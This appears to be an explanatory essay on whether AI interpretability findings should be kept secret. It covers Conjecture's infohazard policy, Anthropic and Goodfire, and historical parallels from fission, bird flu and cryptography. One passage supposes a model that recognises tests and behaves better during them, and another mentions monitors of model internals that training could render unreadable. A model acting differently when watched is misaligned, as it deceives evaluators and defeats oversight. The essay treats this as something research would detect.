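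Clark's data turned out to be hard to interpret. Ambitious research programmes often fail, whether or not they are secret, and Soares didn't list secrecy among the possible causes. MIRI still had funding, with donors giving it more than $6 million in 2020. But Soares had predicted a faster pace, and slow progress was one of his reasons for giving up. Outsiders haven't seen the unpublished findings, so they can't tell whether a critic would have spotted a fatal flaw in 2018 or whether the findings were ever dangerous.

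### Conjecture's access lists

Conjecture, an alignment company founded in March 2022, wrote more detailed rules that July and published them so that others could hold it to them. The *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that could speed up the development of very powerful AI. A new technique for training networks faster counts as hazardous. So does the fact that Conjecture uses a published technique to train networks faster, because revealing this would draw attention to the technique.

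The policy has three levels, secret, private and public, which Apollo Research later used too. Each secret project has a written list of the people who may know about it. A private project is open to named groups, which can include another organisation. Any project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. It can be opened to a group only if everyone on its list agrees, along with a coordinator who knows all the company's secrets. The coordinator was Connor Leahy, the chief executive. A private project can be published only if all its members agree and then persuade a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

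Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders, loses their job. The company treats honest mistakes more leniently because it wants people to report them.

Conjecture justified these restrictions with some arithmetic. If each of $n$ people keeps a secret with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is

$$L = 1-p^{\,n}$$

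In the earlier invented example, keeping the finding closed was worth $2-5L$, where $L$ is the chance of a leak, so it stops being worthwhile when $L$ reaches 0.4. This limits how many people may see the finding.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Leak chance with 30 people | Largest worthwhile circle |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 26% | 50 |
| 95% | 79% | 9 |
| 90% | 96% | 4 |

The table leaves out what extra people contribute. Conjecture itself thought that researchers benefit a lot from asking many people about their work, so a group of four may be safe but get little out of the finding.

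The policy also advises employees to prefer talking to writing, to remember that a shared Google document may still contain deleted text in its history, and to avoid bragging, especially to romantic interests. Conjecture expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on its staff, many of whom socialised mainly with colleagues and mostly talked about work. Because lonely or stressed people are more likely to leak, it considered giving everyone at least one project they could discuss, or letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret one.

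Readers of the policy also noticed that if everyone on a list has to agree before a project becomes less secret, each added person makes the project harder to open. They noticed too that Leahy, as the only one who knew everything, would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. One reader expected consultations that should take days to take months. That reader's own organisation tried to depend on outsiders as little as possible because they usually responded too slowly.

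Conjecture hoped that others would adopt similar rules, so that two organisations could talk openly and know what each would do with the information. It said that by mid-2023 many people had expressed support, but no other organisation had publicly committed to such a policy. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from AI. Companies close for many reasons, so the closure is weak evidence about Conjecture's secrecy rules.

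Better evidence comes from Beren, a researcher who had worked there. In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), Beren doesn't name any organisation but describes problems he saw first-hand. People often told Beren they had an idea that might substantially advance capabilities. When Beren eventually heard the idea, it had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. These people had not searched the literature properly, partly because they thought the idea too dangerous to pursue. Many other ideas look new only because some doctoral student tried them, failed, and couldn't publish the failure.

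Under Conjecture's policy, access to a secret is not a sign of status, but Beren saw it become one. A person with a secret idea seems clever and responsible, and nobody can show that the idea is worthless. Leaders can defend a decision by appealing to reasons they can't share, and can use confidentiality rules against whistleblowers.

Beren would therefore allow secrecy only if a finding has no use for safety and there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical conference paper, works on real systems at scale, and isn't already known. The safety condition would exempt nearly every interpretability finding from secrecy, including the powerful ones that Soares worried about, since these would be useful for both safety and capabilities. The demand for evidence is also a problem, because someone has to do capabilities research to get it.

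Someone who replied to Beren suggested leaving a risky idea alone until somebody else publishes it and doing other alignment work in the meantime. Waiting loses nothing if the idea is wrong. They also pointed out that Beren's experience may not be typical, since Conjecture apparently wanted to be ahead of everyone else in some capabilities.

### A company that builds leading models

MIRI and Conjecture mainly had to keep findings from outsiders, but at a company such as Anthropic, the people best placed to use an interpretability finding to build a stronger model may be the researchers' own colleagues.

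In the 2023 debate about publication, one participant pointed out that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. Another questioned treating the company as a single unit, since parts of it were surely trying to improve capabilities but the interpretability team didn't seem to be.

The first participant replied that incentives are easier to predict for an organisation than for a team, and that claims that a team has quite different goals from its employer have a poor record. The participant suspected the team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights for the company's capabilities work. A third person doubted this, at least if it meant that managers chose the team's topics or gave it targets for improving models. They thought it more likely that the team chose its own research and that the company influenced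 it through hiring and culture.

This narrowed the disagreement. The first participant explained that the pressure could come from wanting to impress colleagues, who would be most excited by work that made models more useful. It might not be the main pressure on the team, but it would still be substantial. Someone else thought the team would be delighted to make networks much better understood without making them smarter, but that the company also valued the research for the advantage it might bring over OpenAI. This person didn't mind that motive, provided the researchers had some power inside the company and good reason to expect it to use any new capabilities responsibly.

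Amodei's later promise to seek a commercial advantage from interpretability confirms that the company has such an interest, but it doesn't show how much pressure the team feels. The team's aims matter most when it chooses a topic. The effect of a result depends more on who can read it and what they want to do with it. A researcher who cares only about safety may post a finding on an internal page, and an engineer in the same company may use it to make the next model cheaper to train.

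Keeping a finding secret does not reduce $C_1$, the harm from insiders' use. If a leading company keeps a finding to itself, alignment researchers elsewhere cannot use it, but some of the engineers most likely to use it for capabilities still can, and they gain a lead over their competitors.

That lead might be good. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues argue that accidents are least likely if the first group to build extremely capable AI is careful. Even if nine in ten developers are careful, the tenth may release a powerful model first, and open publication helps it catch up. A careful company that is well ahead can spend more time on safety. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the leaders being responsible, and that concentrating power in a few firms could be undesirable if they aren't. A company could also use its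 lead to develop AI faster.

To reduce $C_1$, the company would need a barrier between its interpretability team and the people who improve its models. Separate files and chat channels would be easy to set up, but people who change teams take their knowledge with them, and so do executives who supervise both sides. Information would have to flow only to the interpretability team, which needs the models and details of their training. Somebody would also have to decide what may cross the barrier. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies set up review boards, with members from their safety and security teams, for decisions about publishing. The same kind of board could control what passes between teams.

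The barrier would have to let warnings through and hold explanations back. Suppose the interpretability team finds that a model recognises tests and behaves better during them. It can tell the executives, who can delay the release. But the engineers may be unable to correct the behaviour without learning how the model recognises tests, and that explanation might also help them build a more capable model. A barrier therefore blocks some of the safety value as well as some of the harm. If it lets through a share $a$ of the safety value and a share $b$ of the harm, then without a leak closure is worth

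$$V_{\text{closed}} = a\,S_1 - b\,C_1 - K$$

Take the invented values $S_1=4$ for safety value, $C_1=3$ for harm and $K=1$. Closure without a barrier then has a net value of $4-3-1=0$. A barrier that prevents two thirds of the harm but also loses a fifth of the safety value raises this to $3.2-1-1=1.2$. If the barrier instead loses half of the safety value, the net value falls back to $2-1-1=0$.

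AI companies can restrict access internally when they want to, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their recent findings in cryptography. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait, which Amodei announced in November 2026, before it uses each new frontier model for its own capabilities research. Like the barrier, this keeps something valuable from the company's capabilities researchers for a while. But it holds back a model instead of an explanation, and it ends on a fixed date, whatever anyone has learned by then. Applied to an interpretability finding, it would delay insiders' use by two weeks.

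### Goodfire's line of retreat

Goodfire, which sells interpretability, fits neither pattern because it has commercial reasons both to show potential customers what it can do and to keep competitors from copying it. In a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, its founding team explained how it tries to balance these interests with its mission. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit.

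Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said it was very important to get the company's work out and that it wanted to develop its methods in public as far as possible. Goodfire had described its work on hallucinations in enough detail to serve as a recipe, and would say more about its other training techniques as it became more confident in them.

McGrath gave two reasons for the delay. One was commercial, which he mentioned because he expected some listeners to roll their eyes if he cited only safety. The other was that research into training with interpretability might be very useful, very dangerous, or both, so Goodfire wanted a "line of retreat". If a team publishes every step except the last and then discovers that the last one leads to something terrible, stopping achieves little, because readers can take that step themselves. McGrath admitted that this made him more guarded than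 he found comfortable as a scientist.

The argument addresses a weakness in judging findings one at a time. Suppose a dangerous method takes five individually harmless steps. A reviewer who assesses each step separately will approve the first four, and an outsider then needs only the fifth. A team that waits until it understands the whole method can still withhold all of it. The drawback is that outsiders, who might see where the research is heading before the team does, can't warn the team during those steps.

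Outsiders also can't easily tell which of McGrath's reasons explains a particular delay. A technique that makes models much better is both commercially valuable and a possible capabilities externality, so both reasons favour keeping it private. The two reasons favour different decisions only in unusual cases. Goodfire could show that safety matters to its decisions by withholding a dangerous technique that would have brought it publicity, or by giving away a safe one that competitors would pay for.

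The interviewer remarked that some secrets about training models could be stated in three sentences and be worth tens of millions of dollars, and wondered about patents. Balsam didn't take up the suggestion. A patent holder has to publish the method but can sue companies that use it without a licence, so a patent would protect Goodfire's revenue while letting safety researchers read the method. It would do little to prevent capabilities externalities, because a developer that trains its models in private could use the method without anyone noticing.

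Balsam said that if Goodfire solved alignment, it obviously wouldn't keep the solution to itself for profit and would find a way to spread it. If it decided that its techniques were dangerous, he said, it would make "the appropriate decisions". He also said Goodfire has a commercial reason for caution, because it sells monitors that watch a model's internals while it runs, and a training method that made those internals unreadable would ruin one of its products. This gives the company a reason to look for that danger, but less reason to worry about methods that make models much more powerful while leaving them readable.

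### A network of trusted researchers

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares proposed a network of people from different organisations who would try to understand modern AI systems, promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities, and share freely with each other. This could recover some of what a single group loses by keeping its findings closed, since members could repeat each other's experiments on different models and share auditing methods between companies.

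Bushnaq suggested honour-based confidentiality agreements for such exchanges between organisations, which had little infrastructure for them in 2023. Someone replying to Soares proposed central lists of trusted people and organisations, standard security levels and perhaps a forum off the public internet, and wanted trials to begin immediately. James Payor imagined a version of LessWrong where authors choose their readers, who sign a promise not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but couldn't quite picture it working. When someone asked for examples of people who had tried sharing within a trusted cluster, Payor didn't offer any.

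Conjecture's policy included a small version of the idea, in which two organisations could share a project if each had a coordinator with access to it and both trusted the same people to settle disputes. The policy relied mainly on reputation to keep them honest. Anyone who leaked an agreed secret would be "forever tarnished", and Conjecture thought this deterrent was enough while the field was small.

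A finding is harder to keep closed when more people see it. Five organisations with 30 members each make 150 people. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that nobody leaks is only 22%. In the earlier example, closure would be worthwhile only if each person were at least 99.7% reliable. Soares wanted members to share freely, whereas Conjecture told employees only what they needed to know. A large network would probably need some of Conjecture's restrictions, and would then lose some of the exchange that made it attractive.

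The promise itself is difficult to enforce. A leaked document is at least visible, but members also promise not to *use* what they know, and an engineer who applies an insight inside a company leaves little trace. If anyone asks, the engineer can say that they thought of it independently, which may even be true. Suppose a member would gain $G$ by breaking the promise and lose $R$ if others found out, and that they would find out with probability $d$. Then the threat deters a purely self-interested member only if

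$$dR > G$$

If the others would notice one violation in ten, a member's reputation has to be worth more to them than ten times what the violation brings in. When secrets are worth tens of millions of dollars, reputation alone may not be enough. Most members would presumably also keep their word because they share the network's aims, so choosing members well matters more than punishing them.

Researchers at the leading AI companies are the difficult candidates. They can study the most powerful models, and a network without them would miss much of the field's best work. But their employers may expect to benefit from whatever they learn, and may have a legal claim to what they discover at work. A promise to the network would then conflict with their employment contract. The network could ask the company to join, but a company that builds powerful models would have to set up internal barriers,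 because an individual's promise can't replace them.

Newcomers have no record by which anyone could judge them. Yet Beren expects most of the insights needed for alignment to come from people outside today's trusted group. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his first great discoveries, and could hardly have made them if a few elite professors had kept physics to themselves. If only people who were machine learning experts in 2012 had been allowed to see later advances, almost everyone who has contributed since would have been shut out. Beren also expects the insiders to be overwhelmed by requests to judge whether ideas are dangerous. A network could admit beginners in stages, giving them harmless material first, but someone would have to teach and vouch for them.

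Verification would remain weak even if members were honest. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies store unpublished findings in private repositories that record when each one arrived. In a network, these records could give researchers credit for work they can't publish and show who had a finding before it appeared in a product. They couldn't prove that the product's designers had copied the finding. They also wouldn't reassure outsiders, who would have to trust the network's claims that its findings were valuable and that nobody was misusing them.

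For the same reason, outsiders can't easily tell whether a network like this exists in 2026. Conjecture advised its staff to avoid even implying that they had hazardous projects, and a network that followed this advice would not advertise itself. MIRI and Conjecture, the first two organisations to try closure, are no longer obvious places to start such a network, since MIRI now works mainly on policy and Conjecture is winding down. Researchers at different organisations can still agree to share drafts in confidence without any institution, but only with people they already know.

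## How physics, virology and cryptography handled the same choice

In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to set up a network of trusted physicists in several countries who would keep studying uranium but stop publishing results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. People in the 2023 debate about interpretability appealed to this history. One thought that withholding a specific result that pointed towards a bomb could be right, but that withholding physics in general, in case someone used it to build one, would achieve almost nothing. Another replied that the scientists who first studied fission hadn't been working on weapons either.

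### Nuclear fission

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. All of them published within weeks, and physicists everywhere wanted to know whether the splitting released more neutrons. If each fission releases $\nu$ neutrons, and a fraction $f$ of them split another nucleus, each generation of fissions is larger than the last by a factor of

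$$k = f\,\nu$$

A chain reaction grows if $k$ is greater than 1. If $k$ is 2, 80 generations turn one fission into about $10^{24}$, nearly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February to suggest restraint in publishing. In March two groups at Columbia University, Szilard's and Enrico Fermi's, found that each fission released about two neutrons. They sent their papers to a journal but asked it to delay publication. On 18 March Joliot-Curie's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose that everyone stop publishing, and a British physicist expected British journals to cooperate. Joliot-Curie refused, partly because a group in Washington had already reported neutrons from fission. On 22 April his group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too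 high but showed that a chain reaction might work. Within days physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had alerted the German authorities, who held a first meeting on uranium before the end of the month.

The Columbia groups had kept their result secret for only a few weeks. Joliot-Curie opposed Nazi Germany, but he had his own priorities, and in May his group applied for patents on nuclear energy.

Szilard had more success at keeping results secret in 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, since absorption lowers $f$. Graphite was the cheap candidate, but commercial graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Fermi's group measured purer graphite and found that it would probably work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. By Szilard's account, Fermi lost his temper but agreed when a senior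 colleague made the same request. American journals also began sending papers on fission to a committee, which asked physicists to hold back the sensitive ones. After the war, the *Physical Review* printed some of these with their original dates of receipt, so the physicists still got credit.

Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg in January 1941 and overestimated how many neutrons it absorbed, apparently because of impurities. The German project relied on heavy water instead, most of it from a single plant in Norway, which saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked in 1943. In the popular account, Germany failed to build a working reactor because Fermi's graphite measurement was not published.

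Historians doubt that withholding the graphite measurement mattered so much. Wilhelm Hanle, one of the Göttingen physicists who had raised the alarm in 1939, identified the impurities in 1941. The historian Mark Walker argues that the German army knew purified graphite would work but considered it too expensive when heavy water was available from Norway. By early 1942 the army had also concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and its project stayed tiny compared with the American one. Publishing the measurement might have changed Germany's choice of material without bringing it much closer to a bomb.

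Stopping publication also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet intelligence already had reports from spies in Britain, so his letter didn't reveal the project, but anyone with a good library could have drawn the same conclusion.

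The secrecy mainly benefited the American bomb project. Szilard had wanted it to keep Germany from building a weapon. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, he and about 70 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender, and the government used it anyway. He had helped restrict the research to a small group but had no control over what that group did with his findings. An interpretability team inside a company that builds powerful models could likewise have no control over how the company uses its findings.

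One commenter in 2023 said that quantum mechanics has no separate branches for bombs and reactors, and expected the same of neural network theory. The graphite measurement fits this, since graphite reactors produced plutonium for bombs and later electricity. But a country had to purify many tons of graphite to use the measurement, whereas an engineer can try an idea from an interpretability paper on a small network within days. American physicists also shared an enemy and soon an employer, while AI companies compete with each other.

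### Bird flu

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with a confirmed infection. That year two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which genetic changes health authorities should watch for. The US government paid for the work.

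Both groups had submitted papers by the end of August. In December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, and sharing those details privately with officials and scientists who needed them. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to follow its recommendation if the government set up a way to share the missing details.

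The US government never set up a system for sharing the withheld details with selected people. Officials would have had to choose recipients in many countries and find a legal basis for giving them information while denying it to everyone else. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that this wasn't practical and favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the advisory board looked at revised papers, which made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government still made Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper abroad. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

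In January 2012, 39 flu scientists, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, separately announced a 60-day pause in experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible. The pause, which ended up lasting a year, didn't prevent the two finished papers from coming out, and the board's advice in December hadn't stopped anyone from doing further experiments.

In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for experiments that might make flu and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. That summer, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The government wanted to prevent accidents, so it restricted the research but not its publication. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it had a new procedure for reviewing such projects.

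Withholding a paper can keep a recipe from a terrorist but can't stop a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it. Stopping new experiments prevents such accidents, but not the misuse of a paper that already exists. Virologists and officials therefore had to decide separately whether to publish and whether to continue experiments. In 2012, they published the existing results and suspended new work.

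The details stayed out of print for less than a year. Secrecy ended because the authorities changed their minds, not because the full papers leaked to the public or someone rediscovered the results. It is hard to say who benefited from publication. Supporters hoped it would help surveillance teams recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics replied that surveillance was too slow and patchy for this, and that other combinations of changes might be just as dangerous.

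Interpretability research has no close equivalent of the laboratory accident, because an explanation of a neural network can't escape and infect anyone. A funding pause would also have much less effect, since companies such as Anthropic and Goodfire pay for their own interpretability research, while most flu laboratories depend on public money. The failure to share the redacted details is more relevant. Governments couldn't agree on a list of recipients in three months, even though health officials had no wish to misuse the details. With interpretability findings, the developers of powerful models are among the people who most need them and are also the most likely to use them for capabilities.

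### Public-key cryptography

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to communicate securely had to meet first to exchange a secret key (Stanford, 2026). With public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message using the recipient's public key, and only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it.

A toy example uses the prime numbers 3 and 11. The recipient publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3, and keeps the number 7 private. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power and takes the remainder after division by 33. The recipient raises the result to the seventh power and again takes the remainder:

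$$4^3 \bmod 33 = 31, \qquad 31^7 \bmod 33 = 4$$

Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private number. Real keys use primes with hundreds of digits, and their security depends on nobody being able to recover the primes from their product.

James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a way to do it with prime numbers, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related method for agreeing on a secret key. GCHQ told only the US National Security Agency (NSA) about this work.

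Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and their own version of Williamson's method in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially Cocks's method in 1977, and it became known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ acknowledged the earlier work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ got very little out of its lead, and the finding had almost no safety value while it stayed secret. The calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and neither agency made much use of the methods before outsiders published them. The outsiders also saw that the methods could be used for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and which the British apparently hadn't pursued. The world probably didn't lose much from the secrecy, because outsiders rediscovered the methods within a few years and online shopping, which made them indispensable,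 was still two decades away. Ellis, Cocks and Williamson lost most, since other people became famous for the same discoveries.

A finding can be useful even if it is kept secret. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard for the US government discovered a powerful attack on ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the standard against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the attack secret. Everyone who used the standard was protected without knowing about the danger. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994.

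This secret lasted about 16 years. The finding still kept much of its safety value, because IBM could build it into a product that other people used, as an AI company can with a private interpretability method. But IBM's silence also led outsiders to suspect that the NSA had planted a weakness, since nobody would explain some of the design choices. The suspicion was reasonable, because the agency had also favoured a short key, which made the standard easier to break by brute force.

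Little cryptography research was done in the open in the early 1970s, which must have helped GCHQ keep its secret. Some interpretability findings are harder for outsiders to rediscover than mathematical ones, because a discovery about one company's private model requires that model's weights. But the discoveries that worry people most are about transformers in general, and those can usually also be made on models whose weights are public.

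### The dispute of December 2026

In 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do about cryptographic discoveries made by their own models, and they published some of them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes one attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

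In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They didn't think the weaknesses were an immediate threat, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

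Anthropic published an attack only if nobody relied on the system it targeted, and withheld it otherwise. Interpretability researchers have no test this simple, because they can't look up which future architectures a finding would improve.

On 2 December the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and urged a faster upgrade of the country's digital infrastructure. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies had been discussing their progress with officials since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

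The NSA reportedly also wanted the research itself paused. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's since November, and that OpenAI also paused. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and in it the companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is odd if their own research was on hold at the time.

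They took that argument from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, published the day before, Goldwasser (2026) insisted that being careful about disclosure is different from slowing discovery. Goldwasser welcomed careful disclosure, particularly when people need time to protect systems in use, but not slower discovery, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

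Even if others will make the same discoveries anyway, careful disclosure in cryptography gives people time to make repairs before the details come out. They can switch to the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics without these weaknesses. Stopping the research would only delay defenders in learning about the next weakness.

One argument for a pause remains, which is that China can't steal discoveries the companies haven't made. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared such theft. The argument is weaker if China would soon have made the same discoveries on its own. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months.

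Those 90 days are also short compared with the time needed for repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, with the critical ones earlier, and most organisations will presumably take longer. If Chinese developers found the weaknesses as soon as their models caught up, secrecy would end before the repairs were finished. But the estimate is about models' general ability, and someone would still have to look for the weaknesses.

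The warning revealed part of the secret almost at once. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the two days after the announcement. The experts who knew the details had, as Soghoian understood it, sworn to keep them secret. But Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the attack affected RSA and elliptic curves, the two main methods of web encryption. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out that the attack might concern a common type of elliptic curve and need no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, heard from a source that someone had broken one such curve, at least in the technical sense cryptographers use.

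Any of these guesses may be wrong, but they would still help a rival decide where to look. The government could hardly have avoided this, because people can't replace a weak algorithm without knowing which one it is. Vague warnings carry risks too. Soghoian, an independent security expert, feared that frightened organisations would rush their upgrades and break important systems.

Soghoian also asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. Nobody outside the agency can tell. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, so its view of which findings should stay secret may differ from the public's.

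The agency's proposed rules would give it more influence over both decisions. According to Geo News, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. Soghoian expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. The US government had already failed to control strong encryption in the 1990s.

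Some foreign cryptographers also risk losing access to their own work if the government classifies it, as happened to two refugee physicists in Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that an atomic bomb might need surprisingly little uranium. The British committee that studied their calculation at first excluded them because they were officially enemy aliens.

### How long the secrets lasted

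The older cases allow a rough comparison.

| Finding | Kept secret by | Duration | How secrecy ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission | Columbia, 1939 | A few weeks | Paris published first |
| Low absorption in pure graphite | US physicists, 1940 | About 5 years | The US described its reactors after the war |
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1970 | 6 years | Rediscovery |
| Encryption with prime numbers | GCHQ, 1973 | 4 years | Rediscovery |
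| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, 1974 | About 16 years | Rediscovery |
| Details of the H5N1 experiments | Researchers and journals, 2011 | Under a year | Decision to publish |

Rediscovery ended most of these secrets. None ended through a leak to the public, though Soviet spies learned about the American reactors during the war. The table can't include findings that are still secret, so it probably makes secrecy look less durable than it is.

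How quickly rediscovery comes depends on how many people are looking. Suppose $N$ outsiders are able to make a discovery, and each has the same small chance $\lambda$ per year of doing so. The chance that it stays secret for $t$ years is

$$e^{-N\lambda t}$$

and secrecy lasts $1/(N\lambda)$ years on average. If ten people could have found Cocks's method, and they needed four years, that is one discovery in 40 years of individual work. With 30 people looking, the same secret would last 16 months on average, and with 600, the size of the 2025 interpretability workshop, it would last 24 days. Those 600 work on many different problems, though, so the figure for 30 is probably closer for any one finding.

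However, AI systems now look for weaknesses too. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, within the same few months, while testing new models. Once AI systems can make a discovery on request, a secret may last only until a competitor has an equally good model and thinks to ask it. If this becomes true of interpretability, keeping a finding private will often delay its spread by months instead of years. A delay of months is useful to someone replacing an encryption algorithm, but when a finding makes AI systems more capable, the delay is useful only if people use it to make those systems safer.

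Small groups kept secrets best. A few employees at GCHQ and IBM said nothing for decades, as the law or their employer required. Spies still got into the American bomb project, although most of its more than 100,000 employees were told as little as possible. But a small group leaves out the people most likely to make the same discovery. Szilard's plan failed because one team in Paris wouldn't join, whereas the flu researchers' pause held for a year because the 39 who signed it included most of the leaders of a small field. To delay the spread of a major interpretability finding for long, a group would need to include every company able to rediscover it, and therefore many of the engineers who could use it to build stronger models.
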